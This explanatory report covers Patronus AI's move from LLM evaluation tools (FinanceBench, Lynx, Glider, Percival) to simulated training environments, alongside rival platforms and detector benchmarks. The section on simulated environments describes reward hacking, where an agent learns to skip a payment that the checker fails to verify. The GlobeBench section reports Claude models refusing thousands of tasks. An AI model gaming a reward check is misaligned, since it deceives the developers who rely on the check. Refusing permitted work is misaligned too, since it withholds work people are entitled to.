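# Patronus AI's position in the AI assurance market

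## Patronus AI and the business of checking AI systems

Patronus AI is a San Francisco company that Anand Kannappan and Rebecca Qian, two former Meta researchers, founded in 2023. It first sold businesses software for checking the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants. It now builds simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Its main customers are now the companies that develop the models. The original business is part of AI assurance, the work of measuring and checking an AI system so that someone can justifiably rely on it.

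### One question about Boeing

Suppose a bank gives its analysts an assistant that answers questions from company filings. An analyst asks for Boeing's cost of goods sold in the 2022 financial year. The right answer is $63,078 million. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) uses this question as an example in its test set for financial AI. Instead of relying on the model's memory, the bank's software searches a store of filings, cut into short passages, for those closest in meaning to the question, and gives them to the model with the question. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant confidently replies with Boeing's cost for 2021.

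A trace is the step-by-step record of that run: the question, the search, the passages that came back, the full prompt, any calls to tools such as a calculator, and the reply. It shows where the error occurred. If the passages came from the 2021 report, the search went wrong, but if they came from the right page, the model misread the table. Observability means keeping such records for a system in daily use so that someone can find and explain its failures.

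Nobody can read every trace, so the bank has a second language model score the replies. This judge model receives the question, the passages, the reply and sometimes a known correct answer, and returns a verdict. According to Patronus AI's *Evaluator Reference Guide*, every verdict in the company's system was a pass or a fail, and any underlying score ran from 0 to 1. A judge that only compares the reply with the passages can catch a hallucination, meaning a statement that is false or that the supplied documents do not support. But it may well pass the 2021 figure if the search fetched the 2021 report, because the reply then agrees with its source. A judge that also had the known answer would fail it.

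A guardrail puts this kind of check between the model and the analyst, and blocks or changes a bad reply before anyone reads it. It has to be quick, and it has to work without a known answer, because a new question doesn't have one. NVIDIA built a connection to Patronus AI's scoring service into NeMo Guardrails, its toolkit for such checks, as its *Patronus Evaluate API Integration* explains.

Known answers are more useful before release. The bank keeps a fixed list of questions and answers, including the one about Boeing, and reruns it whenever it changes the model, rewords the prompt or splits the filings differently. This regression test shows whether a fix in one place has broken something elsewhere.

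The bank's assistant only answers questions, but an agent that has to find the filing, fill in a spreadsheet and write to a colleague can go wrong at any step. The bank would rather find these errors before the agent runs on its live systems. A simulated environment is a working replica of the software in which the agent's actions have consequences, and it includes a task and a check on the result. A model developer can also use the result of the check as a reward in training, so that the agent improves at the task. Traces, judges, guardrails and regression tests appeal to firms that use AI, like the bank, whereas the natural buyer of a simulated environment is a firm that trains models. This difference in customers explains much of what Patronus AI has done since 2025.

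### Founders, rounds and investors

The company launched on 14 September 2023. Qian had led research on responsible language technology at Meta AI, and Kannappan had worked at Meta Reality Labs on ways to explain what machine-learning models do. In its launch release, Patronus AI (2023) described a platform that scored models for faults such as hallucination, generated adversarial tests (inputs designed to provoke a failure) and compared models for a given use. Its first partners were the AI firms Cohere, Nomic AI and Naologic. Companies in older industries such as finance were due to try the product in the following months. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $3 million seed round, and Factorial Capital, the investor Gokul Rajaram and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also took part.

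Notable Capital led the next round, a $17 million Series A in May 2024, which brought the total to $20 million, according to VentureBeat. Another investor group, InvestInData, followed in October 2024. Greenfield Partners led a $50 million Series B on 25 June 2026. Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B to Simulate the Entire World's Intelligence* lists Lightspeed, Notable, Datadog, Samsung, Rajaram and Factorial among the other participants. The company has now raised $70 million.

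Datadog, a publicly traded observability company, has backed Patronus AI since the Series A. It also sells Agent Observability, in which customers can set up judge models by describing a good answer in plain language, as Datadog's *Evaluations* explains. That is close to what Patronus AI used to sell. Datadog's stake is therefore poor evidence that a specialist could hold this market against larger monitoring firms, and by the time Datadog joined the Series B, Patronus AI was pitching something else.

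### FinanceBench

The company's first large piece of research, FinanceBench, appeared two months after the launch. It has 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States, based on 361 filings from 2015 to 2023. Each question comes with an answer, the passage that supports it and a page number. Most of the questions (7,983) were generated from templates, using figures that two annotators copied from financial statements and ratios that a program calculated from those figures. Another 925 came from asking the same 25 analyst's questions about each of 37 companies, such as whether the company had paid a dividend in the last year. Annotators with a background in finance wrote the other 1,323, each for a particular company and report.

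For the test itself Islam and colleagues drew 150 questions, 50 of each kind, and tried four models in 16 configurations. One of the researchers labelled each of the 2,400 replies as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They reported eight configurations in detail:

| Model and what it had to work with | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no documents | 9% | 3% | 88% |
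| Llama 2, searching one store of all filings | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching one store of all filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Llama 2, searching only the right filing | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching only the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude 2, filing in the prompt | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, filing in the prompt | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, given the evidence pages | 85% | 15% | 0% |

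GPT-4-Turbo failed 81% of questions when it searched the common store, a figure that was widely repeated. *Building AI with MongoDB and Patronus AI* (MongoDB, 2024) presented it as a finding that leading models "frequently hallucinated". But GPT-4-Turbo gave no answer in 101 of its 121 failures and a wrong answer in only 20. Islam and colleagues consider a refusal arguably better than a wrong answer because it misleads nobody. Llama 2 got the same number of questions right with the same store but gave 104 wrong answers, which should worry a bank far more.

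The table also shows that much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant text. GPT-4-Turbo's score rose from 19% to 50% when it searched only the right filing, and to 79% when the filing was in its prompt. The score fell to 25% when the question came before the filing instead of after it. Islam and colleagues considered long prompts too slow and costly for business use, and they had to cut the longest filings to between 95,000 and 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). *FinanceBench* was therefore a fair test of the systems a bank might have assembled in late 2023, but a weaker guide to whether the models could read a financial statement.

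The models behind these scores are now several generations old, but newer papers still use the questions. *AgenticRAG* (2026) chose the 150 open ones because the filings behind them are so long, about 143 pages on average. It used a judge model to mark the answers, with a manual review, whereas the 2023 team had marked everything by hand. *Bad Genius* (2026) used the benchmark with GPT-5.4. However, *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found that nine of the 150 questions were no longer usable because the source documents were broken or missing, and classed 53 of the remaining 141 as retrieving a single figure. The original paper also acknowledged that some questions were simple enough to answer without any documents and that some reference answers were open to dispute.

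### Lynx, Glider and Percival

Unlike a test set, which uses questions that already have answers, the products had to judge replies to questions nobody had answered. Lynx, released in July 2024, was the most specialised of them. It takes a question, a reply and the retrieved text, and decides whether the text supports the reply. Patronus AI's *Supercharge Your AI with Smarter Evaluations* gives a very simple sample request, in which the question is "Who are you?", the source text gives the name John, and the reply gives the name Barry, so Lynx should fail the reply. The company published the model's files openly, in versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

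On the same sales page, Patronus AI claimed to be "+18% better" at detecting hallucinations than judges that ran on OpenAI's models. The figure is the company's own, and it is unclear whether it means percent or percentage points. The company also offered a more concrete contractual guarantee that its evaluators would agree with human reviewers 90% of the time. At exactly that rate, a bank that checked 10,000 replies a day would receive about 1,000 verdicts a day that a human reviewer would dispute. That may be good enough for spotting trends, but it is harder to accept for blocking individual replies, particularly if the errors cluster in the difficult cases.

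Glider, from December 2024, is a more general judge. The customer writes the pass criteria and a scoring rubric, and Glider grades any text against them and explains its grade. The bank, for example, could require every reply to state the financial year and the unit. Glider has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. In *Patronus Evaluators* (2025), the company recommended Glider for quick checks and guardrails, and a slower product called Judge for cases that needed more reasoning.

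Both of these score a piece of text. An agent may fail dozens of steps before it produces its final text, and one early error can spoil every later step that depends on it, as SiliconANGLE (2025) described when Patronus AI launched Percival in May 2025. Percival analyzes an agent's whole trace. According to Patronus AI's *Concepts*, it looks for more than 20 types of failure in reasoning, planning and tool execution, groups similar failures and proposes changes to the prompt. Customers could add their own failure types, such as a breach of company policy.

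Patronus AI's *Tracing and Debugging Agents with Percival* demonstrates this on a toy insurance agent that reads a claim, looks up the weather and writes a report. The final report was correct, so a judge that compared it with the reference answer would have had no reason to fail it. But the trace showed that the agent's first attempt to call the report-writing tool had failed. Percival found that the agent had left out arguments the tool needed and suggested spelling them out in the prompt. After that change, the agent ran without an error. The example is a good argument for reading traces as well as answers, but it is weak evidence of Percival's skill. There were only three test claims, and the weather tool failed at random about 30% of the time. The demonstration's own code also hadn't marked the two arguments as required, which a developer with the trace open could probably have found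 unaided.

TRAIL, a benchmark that the company introduced within weeks of Percival, tests the skill more seriously. It asks a model to find and classify errors in agent traces that human annotators have already labelled, again with more than 20 error types. The leading models of the time scored below 11%. This suggested that customers could not rely on a general chatbot to diagnose a trace, which is an argument for a specialised tool. But such a tool also had to use language models, so the low scores are also a reason to want proof that it does much better. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the 11% figure should not be used to judge what they can do now.

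### The change of business

Patronus AI's products page divides the company's history into two phases. In the first, from 2022 to 2025, it evaluated models on static data sets, and in the second, from 2025, it improves agents on long tasks in realistic settings. The page's first phase starts a year before the company was founded. The page lists the evaluation platform, Glider, Lynx and Percival alongside "World Models for Digital Workflows", so it dates from a time when the company offered both product lines.

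That overlap lasted at least until the late summer of 2025. The company published its overview of evaluators on 20 August, and the insurance demonstration contains a claim dated 3 September. Before the Series B, Kannappan told VentureBeat that revenue had grown fifteenfold in a year, largely because of the new training environments, and that the company could now "move higher up the stack" in what it sold and to whom. He gave no absolute figures, so it is hard to judge the company's size from that growth. The Series B announcement of June 2026 focused on Digital World Models, which predict how software will respond to an agent, and treated static evaluation sets as something the field was leaving behind.

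By the end of 2026, Patronus AI had closed its old product line. In the undated notice *This documentation is retired*, the company states that it no longer offers the evaluation platform and has also retired the scoring service, the developer kits, the evaluators, Lynx, Glider and Percival. New users cannot get the key needed to run the software, and clients with a contract have an offline copy of the manuals. MongoDB's article about the two companies' joint product, updated on 15 October 2026, now describes that product as a reflection of Patronus AI's "earlier work in LLM evaluation". This is limited confirmation, because the article's new description of the company matches Patronus AI's own wording sentence for sentence. The analyst firm Verdantix also lists the company as a developer of training environments and evaluation systems for frontier labs, the companies that build the most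 capable general models.

Some of Patronus AI's work has outlasted its evaluation platform. The Lynx and Glider papers are still public, and the 150 open FinanceBench questions remain free for noncommercial use. The company offers the full set of 10,231 questions for license, aimed at teams that build and train models. This is the only evaluation product from its early years that it still sells. Patronus AI's current home page offers worlds for agents to practise in and training data to correct their mistakes. It does not offer an evaluation platform for customers such as a bank that wants to check whether its assistant quoted the right year.

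## Galileo, Arize, Braintrust and LangSmith

A bank that wanted to check its AI assistant today would probably start with Galileo, Arize, Braintrust or LangSmith. All four platforms combine observability with evaluation, and together they cover most of what Patronus AI used to sell to companies that use AI. Larger software companies bought two of them in 2026, and investors put large sums into the other two. Lack of demand is therefore unlikely to be why Patronus AI left this market.

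### What the platforms do

Galileo, founded in 2021, is the most similar to the old Patronus AI. In *Splunk Observability + Galileo*, Lin describes a library of ready-made evaluators for qualities such as factual grounding and safety, and guardrails that intercept harmful outputs in under 200 milliseconds. The checks can run on Luna-2, a family of small language models that Galileo built for evaluation. Like Lynx and Glider, Luna-2 is based on the idea that a small specialised judge is cheap enough to score every reply. Galileo described an earlier model of this kind in *Luna* (2024), a month before Patronus AI released Lynx.

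Arize started with an older kind of monitoring, which checks machine-learning models for drift (a change in the incoming data that makes a model less accurate). Its main product, Arize AX, now also monitors agents. It tracks an agent's steps and tool calls, shows where delays or errors occur, and measures hallucination rates, according to *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition* (Whiting, 2026). Its traces follow OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, two public standards for recording what software does.

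Braintrust sells much the same combination. SiliconANGLE's *Braintrust lands $80M funding round to become the observability layer for AI* (2026) describes a platform built specifically to monitor AI models and products, which Braintrust wants to make basic infrastructure for any company that runs them.

LangSmith belongs to LangChain, which began in October 2022 as a free package of components for connecting language models to data and tools. MoveTheNeedle.news' *LangChain raises $300m in Series C to expand its AI agent platform* (2026) traces its growth since then. LangChain opened a closed beta of LangSmith in July 2023 so that developers could test their applications and locate faults, and put it on general sale in February 2024. In August 2026, LangChain also began running the infrastructure for customers' agents. LangSmith's natural customers are therefore developers who already build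 with LangChain's software.

Patronus AI started with judges and test sets and didn't release Percival, its trace analyzer, until May 2025. By then developers had been using LangSmith to trace their applications for almost two years.

### The advantage of holding the traces

The trace of the Boeing question contains everything a judge model needs, so a platform that stores the trace can score the reply with no further connection. If the bank buys its judge elsewhere, its engineers have to send the same material to a second company and match the scores to their own records. The bank's security staff also have to approve another supplier that will see its analysts' questions.

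After the verdict, an engineer still needs the trace to find the cause of a failure, and can then add the question to the regression test. This takes a few clicks in a product that holds traces, verdicts and test questions together.

Dynatrace (2026), a large observability company, made a broader version of the argument when it announced that it was buying Arize. It said that AI engineers evaluate models in one set of tools while other teams monitor applications and infrastructure in another, so nobody sees the whole path of a failure. For example, if the job that should have loaded Boeing's 2022 report had crashed overnight, the AI platform would show that the search had returned passages from 2021, but only the infrastructure monitor would show the crash. Dynatrace has a commercial interest in this view. In its survey of 919 leaders of agent projects, 51% named the technical difficulty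 of managing and monitoring agents at scale as a top barrier to putting them into production. That is some evidence of demand for monitoring, but it doesn't show that customers want to buy everything from one supplier.

The advantage is limited because a bank can use public trace standards to send the same record to two systems. Patronus AI's scoring service also worked inside other companies' software, including NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit. A platform with the traces can't keep a specialist out, but the specialist's judge has to be noticeably better to be worth the extra trouble.

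### The deals of 2026

| Platform | Owner | Price or valuation | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galileo | Cisco | Purchase price undisclosed | Announced April 2026, since completed |
| Arize | Dynatrace | $915 million purchase price | Announced 13 August 2026, completed by 2 October |
| Braintrust | Independent; Iconiq led the round | $800 million valuation | February 2026 |
| LangSmith | LangChain; CapitalG led the round | $3 billion valuation of the whole company | November 2026 |

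Cisco is building Galileo into the observability products of Splunk, which it owns. Dynatrace has completed its acquisition of Arize, Daws (2026) reported in *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*. Dynatrace is paying about $815 million of the price in cash and the rest in share awards for Arize employees who join it. It expects the deal to add about two percentage points to its annual recurring revenue growth in the 2027 financial year and to take 1.75 points off its operating margin. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* counts this as the company's third acquisition of 2026.

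The table lists different kinds of prices. Dynatrace bought the whole of Arize, whereas Braintrust's valuation comes from the sale of a small stake. Axios (2026) reported that Braintrust raised $80 million at a valuation of $800 million, including the new money, so the investors received about a tenth of the company. LangChain's valuation, which more than doubled from $1.25 billion in October 2025, covers its frameworks and agent hosting as well as LangSmith. The company's release, in its German version *LangChain sammelt 300 Mio. US-Dollar ein* (2026), assigns the new $300 million to a platform for "agent engineering", a much wider business than evaluation. The fairest comparison with Patronus AI is total money raised, which is $460 million for LangChain and $70 million for Patronus AI.

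Several smaller suppliers have also lost their independence. Anthropic hired the founders and most of the team of Humanloop, an evaluation start-up, in August 2025. The database company ClickHouse bought Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, in January 2026, and in March OpenAI announced it was buying Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for faults and security holes. TechTarget's *Cisco Galileo buy reflects blurring lines in AI observability* also lists ServiceNow's purchase of Traceloop and Snowflake's purchase of Observe. These buyers sell databases, business software or AI models, and most of them treat evaluation as one more feature of a product that customers already have. A company that sells only evaluation therefore has to compete with tools its customers may get as part of an existing contract.

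That doesn't guarantee the combined products will be good. Steve Koelpin, an AI observability engineer at a Fortune 50 company, told TechTarget that Galileo might become part of the normal Splunk workflow or just "another pane of glass nobody wants to manage". If Cisco and Dynatrace integrate their purchases badly, Braintrust and LangSmith stand to gain.

### Gartner's guide and other analysts

Gartner's *Market Guide for AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms* (2026) gave the category its name in February. The research firm defines these platforms as tools for managing the unpredictability of AI systems, which may answer the same question differently on different occasions. They automate evaluations and feed logs, metrics and traces back into them. Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Evaluation and Observability Platforms Reviews and Ratings*, on the firm's review site, sets out eight mandatory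 features:

- records of what the AI system does, from single requests to agent workflows
- automated evaluation runs against a data set
- evaluation both before release and on live traffic
- version control and testing of prompts
- a sandbox for trying out prompts and models
- management of test data
- custom metrics
- support for models from different developers

Gartner's definition lists judge models as one of three ways to score an automated run, along with ordinary code and human judgment. Lynx, a judge model, would therefore be a component of a platform on its own. Patronus AI's full product came closer to being a platform because it could also analyze traces.

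Gartner expects 60% of software engineering teams to adopt such platforms by 2028, up from 18% in 2025, according to Comet, which sells one. The forecast doesn't estimate how much those teams will spend. Gartner also acknowledges that customers may get the features as part of a broader package for developing AI, so adoption could reach 60% with very little of the money going to specialists. Sellers have still been keen to repeat the number, and Splunk offers the guide as a download to prospective customers.

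Dynatrace projects that the AI observability market will be worth more than $10 billion by 2030, but cites no source. Its definition of the market includes graphics processor use, infrastructure health and effects on business processes, so much of that spending would go to something other than checking whether an answer is right.

In May 2026 Gartner's review site listed 12 products in this category, including Galileo, Arize AX, Braintrust and LangSmith but not Patronus AI. The list is a directory of registered products and doesn't show which company leads the market or whose judge is most accurate. Nine of the 12 products had no reviews, and the other three had one rating each. Some descriptions seem to belong to different products. The entry for Braintrust, for example, describes software for managing research and sharing knowledge, and doesn't mention AI evaluation. Datadog, which sells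 a product of this kind, was also missing.

The review site's list also differs from the guide. Openlayer (2026) and Sayari (2026) both announced that the guide names them as representative vendors, but neither was on the list. The guide could likewise include Patronus AI even though the list does not, but this is unconfirmed because Gartner reserves the full guide for its clients and the public abstract names no vendors.

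Other analysts have focused on who inside a company is supposed to check AI output. Torsten Volk of the research firm Omdia told TechTarget about a data analyst whose model had filled gaps in financial reports with invented numbers, which executives then used for investment decisions. Volk added that the IT staff who are mostly responsible for catching such errors don't know where to begin. Stephen Elliot of the research firm IDC advises executives to ask every observability vendor how its product reduces the risk of their AI projects. At Koelpin's company, the existing observability team has taken on responsibility for AI as well. If that is common, it largely explains the acquisitions, because this team already buys from firms such as Splunk, Dynatrace and Datadog.

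Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies evaluate their AI products, thinks the leading tools have very similar features. Buyers who agree will probably choose based on price, support and which tool they already use. Patronus AI's best way to stand out would have been a judge model that was clearly more accurate than the others.

### Lynx against other detectors

Several tests have compared Lynx with other hallucination detectors, and most of the testers had a detector of their own to promote. In *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, Sardana and Mueller (2025) compared five methods on six datasets of questions, retrieved passages and replies. The study was published on the blog of Cleanlab, whose Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) was one of the five. The others were the 70-billion-parameter version of Lynx, Vectara's HHEM, the open judge Prometheus, and a plain request to GPT-4o-mini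 to grade the reply. TLM also ran on GPT-4o-mini.

Sardana and Mueller scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong reply a lower score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. TLM came first or shared the lead on all six datasets. They tested Lynx on only two, because its training data had included the other four, and it wasn't among the leaders on either. TLM and the plain judge did best on FinQA, a set of hard questions about financial reports. Prometheus and TLM did best on ELI5, a set of simplified explanations of complicated subjects, but no method did very well there.

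Cleanlab was right to leave out the four sets, and it published code for repeating the test. Still, two sets provide little evidence for judging Lynx. The study also counted any incorrect reply as a hallucination, even though Lynx is meant to pass replies that agree with the retrieved text.

In *Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, Biswas and Vernier of Datadog compared their detector with the 8-billion-parameter Lynx. In their method, GPT-4o listed every disagreement between the reply and the source, with a quotation from each, and simple code turned the list into a verdict. They also gave GPT-4o the instructions Patronus AI had written for Lynx. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of hallucinations the detector catches).

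On HaluBench, Patronus AI's own benchmark, Datadog's method scored 0.844 and Lynx 0.836, while GPT-4o with Patronus AI's instructions beat both with 0.862. The gaps were wider on RAGTruth, where people had labelled all the replies. Datadog's method scored 0.810, GPT-4o with Patronus AI's instructions 0.777 and Lynx 0.733. Datadog was promoting its own product, but as an investor in Patronus AI it had little reason to make Lynx look bad. These results seem to conflict with Patronus AI's claim to be 18% better than judges running on OpenAI's models, though the claim may refer to the larger Lynx. They also show that an observability company could match Patronus AI's small judge with a general model and careful instructions.

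University researchers Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a wider comparison in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, testing Lynx-8B and 13 other detector set-ups on the six parts of HaluBench and a set of summaries. They also had a model to promote, HDM-4B-RL. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for spotting bad replies and for recognising good ones. The table splits their results by whether Sardana and Mueller had found the data set in Lynx's training data.

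| Detector | All seven sets | Four sets in Lynx's training data | Other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.6 | 86.3 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 81.7 | 86.7 | 75.1 |
| HDM-4B-RL, with reasoning | 79.7 | 82.3 | 76.1 |
| Lynx-8B | 77.3 | 81.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 76.7 | 81.1 | 70.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 73.6 |
| HHEM | 57.6 | 50.5 | 67.1 |

Lynx did far better than HHEM overall and slightly better than GPT-4.1. But its lead over GPT-4.1 came entirely from the four datasets it had been trained on, and it trailed on the other three. HHEM had a similar advantage on RAGTruth, where it got the highest score of any detector. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that HHEM's maker had trained it on RAGTruth data.

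Qwen3-4B, a general model half the size of Lynx-8B with no special training for the task, came within a point of Lynx once it could reason before answering. This is probably the most damaging result for a seller of specialised judges. All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and general ones have since improved a great deal.

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) shows why all these scores can't be combined into one ranking. A detector's score depends on how a benchmark obtained its errors, how people labelled them and what counts as a match. In one example, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the labels mark characters, words, names or sentences. The tests of Lynx also left out Galileo's Luna-2, so they don't show which of the two closest rivals had the better judge.

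A detector with a good benchmark score can also raise many false alarms. Almost half of the replies in HaluBench are hallucinated, so Lynx-8B's precision of 0.831 and recall of 0.841 in Datadog's test imply that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the good replies. If only 5% of the bank's 10,000 daily replies were bad and Lynx performed as well as in the test, it would catch about 420 of the 500 bad replies and flag about 1,500 good ones, so nearly four out of five warnings would be wrong.

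Tamber and colleagues, some of whom worked for Vectara, found that the problem was widespread among other detectors, though they did not test Lynx. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on good and on bad replies, so guessing scores 50%. Across four sets of summaries, no existing method averaged more than 78%. On the hardest set, OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 68.8%. Its score rose to 84% when the prompt also included nine other summaries of the same article with errors already marked by people. A bank could do something similar for filings its analysts ask about often, if someone had reviewed earlier replies, and the natural place for those reviews would be alongside the traces.

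## Scale AI and the suppliers of training environments

Patronus AI's rivals for the business of frontier labs include Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which all grew large by supplying the labs with data made by people. Galileo and LangSmith are not rivals for this business.

### How a simulated environment works

Suppose a lab wants its agent to handle flight changes for an airline. It can't risk real bookings on a half-trained agent, so a supplier builds a replica of the booking system, with a database of passengers and flights, the tools a clerk would use, and the airline's rules. Patronus AI's *AI World Models* provides a suitable task, in which a passenger with a ticket from London to New York on 12 October wants to travel on the 15th instead. One of the two flights that day is full and the other has four seats left. The change costs £145, made up of a £70 fee, £65 in extra fare and £10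 in extra tax.

The agent reads the request and calls a tool that lists the alternatives. The replica returns the flight with free seats and its price. The agent then takes the payment and changes the booking, which alters the replica's database as it would the real one. When the agent stops, a short program inspects the database. The agent earns a reward of 1 if the passenger is on the right flight and has paid £145, and nobody else's booking has changed. Otherwise it gets 0.

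In training, the agent attempts the task many times, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the actions in successful attempts more likely. GRPO, a common method, compares the rewards within a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the algorithm has no difference to learn from, so a task is useful only while the agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

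The lab can also use the same replica as a test by recording how often the agent succeeds and leaving the model unchanged. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with two people from the environment company Prime Intellect, makes the same point about environments in general. Qian told VentureBeat that the distinction between training and evaluation had collapsed. FinanceBench, for example, began as a test, but Patronus AI's *Introducing Generative Simulators* claims that training teams at all the major labs now use it as an environment. A lab that has trained a model on those questions learns little from the model's score on them, so it needs to test on tasks it has kept out of training.

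Mechanize, which sells environments, points out that training uses far more tasks than a human researcher can study. Labs therefore buy training tasks cheaply in bulk, and they pay more for each test case because they want less noise in tests.

The program that checks for success is a weak point in either use. If it checked only the flight and not the payment, the agent could learn to skip the payment. This is called reward hacking, and it was a top concern when Epoch AI, a research group, interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs.

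### Generative Simulators

A fixed set of tasks loses its value once the agent can do them all. In December 2025, Patronus AI announced Generative Simulators, which adjust the difficulty of tasks to the agent's ability. In the company's position paper, *Generative Simulators*, one language model writes the task, chooses the tools and writes the reward function. A second model rejects tasks that don't suit the agent's current ability. The agent attempts the rest and learns from the rewards. The second model then studies the agent's failures to find out whether the task, the tools or the reward was the obstacle. If the average reward is above a set threshold, the next tasks become harder in that respect. If not, the difficulty stays the same or falls. For the airline agent, a harder task might add a connecting flight.

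The paper describes a design and reports no experiments. Patronus AI told VentureBeat that training in its environments had raised task completion by 10% to 20% in areas such as software engineering and customer service, but the article doesn't name the models or give their starting scores. Qian also argued that agents would find it harder to cheat in an environment that kept changing. That is plausible when the loophole is specific to one task. But a language model also writes the reward functions, and if it tends to repeat a mistake, the agent can exploit that mistake in every new task.

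Glider and Percival were still in use alongside the new simulators, according to SiliconANGLE's *Patronus AI's debuts Generative Simulators to support continuous evolution and improvement* (2025).

### Digital World Models

In June 2026, Patronus AI previewed a Digital World Model, which predicts what software such as a booking system would return, so no one has to build the system itself. The customer describes the data, goal, tools and rules in text, and can add instructions, such as making a tool fail so that the agent has to recover. When the agent asks for flights, the model generates the reply that a real booking system would have given.

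In Patronus AI's demonstration, the model correctly left out the fully booked flight and priced the other at £145. With its reasoning switched off, it gave a total of £181, although the charges it listed still added up to £145. An agent trained on that reply would learn from a wrong price.

When it announced the model, Patronus AI compared it with two frontier models in five areas. The model came first in coding, dialogue, research and general tool use, with its largest lead in dialogue. It came last in graphical interfaces, which is unsurprising for a model that works in text. The good results need more caution. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) describes the research behind the model, in which the training data came from nine open-source environments. These include at least seven of the eleven benchmarks that the company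 names for its comparison, among them the only one for dialogue. If the commercial model was trained on similar data, it was predicting the behaviour of software it had already seen.

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it generates the start of a reply before the end. Deshpande used masked diffusion models, which start with the text hidden and fill it in over several passes, in a flexible order. Such a model can in principle determine a total and the separate charges together. To train one, Deshpande hid a random share of each recorded reply and had the model restore it from the remaining text and the history of the run. The training set contained 239,403 runs by various AI models.

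Deshpande also trained ordinary models, with up to 35 billion parameters, on the same data for comparison. SDAR-8B is a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives MAUVE scores, which measure how closely a collection of generated texts resembles the real ones. The best score is 1.

| Test data | SDAR-8B | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| New runs from the nine training environments | 0.982 | 0.932 |
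| OccuBench (unfamiliar) | 0.979 | 0.960 |
| InterCode (unfamiliar) | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| API-Bank (unfamiliar) | 0.772 | 0.840 |

SDAR-8B's clearest lead was in the environments it had trained on. On API-Bank, it scored lower than Qwen3-8B, the ordinary model its developers had adapted it from. MAUVE also measures resemblance to real replies, and a reply can closely resemble a real one even if it gives the wrong fare.

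The experiments with agents are stronger evidence. Deshpande trained three small agents on simulated replies and tested them in three environments the world models had never seen. One agent's success rate in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, rose from 5.7% to 53.6%. Most of that gain did not depend on diffusion, because in matched runs the same agent averaged 48.1% with an ordinary world model and 53.0% with SDAR-8B, a diffusion model. Still, agents trained with SDAR-8B did better in all nine pairings of agent and environment, by 5.3 points on average. SDAR-8B's replies were more varied, and the share of GRPO groups in which every attempt earned the same reward fell from 47.3% to 34.6%.

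Four experts rated 100 of SDAR-8B's predictions and gave them an average of 4.25 out of 5 for correctness. They noticed that after one failed tool call, the model tended to keep predicting failures. It also became less reliable over long runs, passing 96.8% of automatic checks in the first five turns and 91.7% after turn 25. That is a problem for Patronus, whose chief executive, Kannappan, told the press in June that he wants environments in which agents can work for ten weeks.

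### A harder test

In October 2026 Patronus AI's researchers published a less flattering result in *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026). *GlobeBench* tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks in areas such as code, business software and games. In each task the model saw the history of a run and the agent's latest action, and had to predict what the environment would do next. The researchers got the right answers by running the actions in working software.

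GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, solved 49.57% of the tasks. Patronus AI's Digital World Model solved 5.21% and came 19th. It scored below the median of the 18 general models on all 19 skills in the test. The other specialised model, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduced for seven kinds of environment, solved 14.46%. The ranking poorly reflects the ability of some Claude models, which refused thousands of tasks, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks, and scored zero on each refusal.

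The test is demanding because one wrong value fails the whole answer, and in about 60% of the tasks the action has unstated effects, such as freeing a seat on the original flight when a passenger is moved. The 20 models averaged 5.1% on those tasks and 43.5% on tasks where the action changed nothing. Saban and colleagues tested single predictions, whereas Deshpande measured what agents learned over whole runs. A model could do badly at single predictions and still provide useful practice for agents. If the commercial model is as small as the research one, it may also be cheap enough to supply the huge number of replies that training needs.

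Even so, these results make the June comparison look like a poor guide to accuracy. A lab with a strong general model may already have a better simulator than the one Patronus AI sells.

### Scale AI after Meta's investment

Scale AI had both supplied labs and tested their models, on a much larger scale. It built its business on data that people had labelled or written, and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, puts its 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion. It also ran leaderboards that ranked models on expert-written questions, which it kept private so that labs couldn't train on them. With the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, it produced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance projects. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, to help evaluate models.

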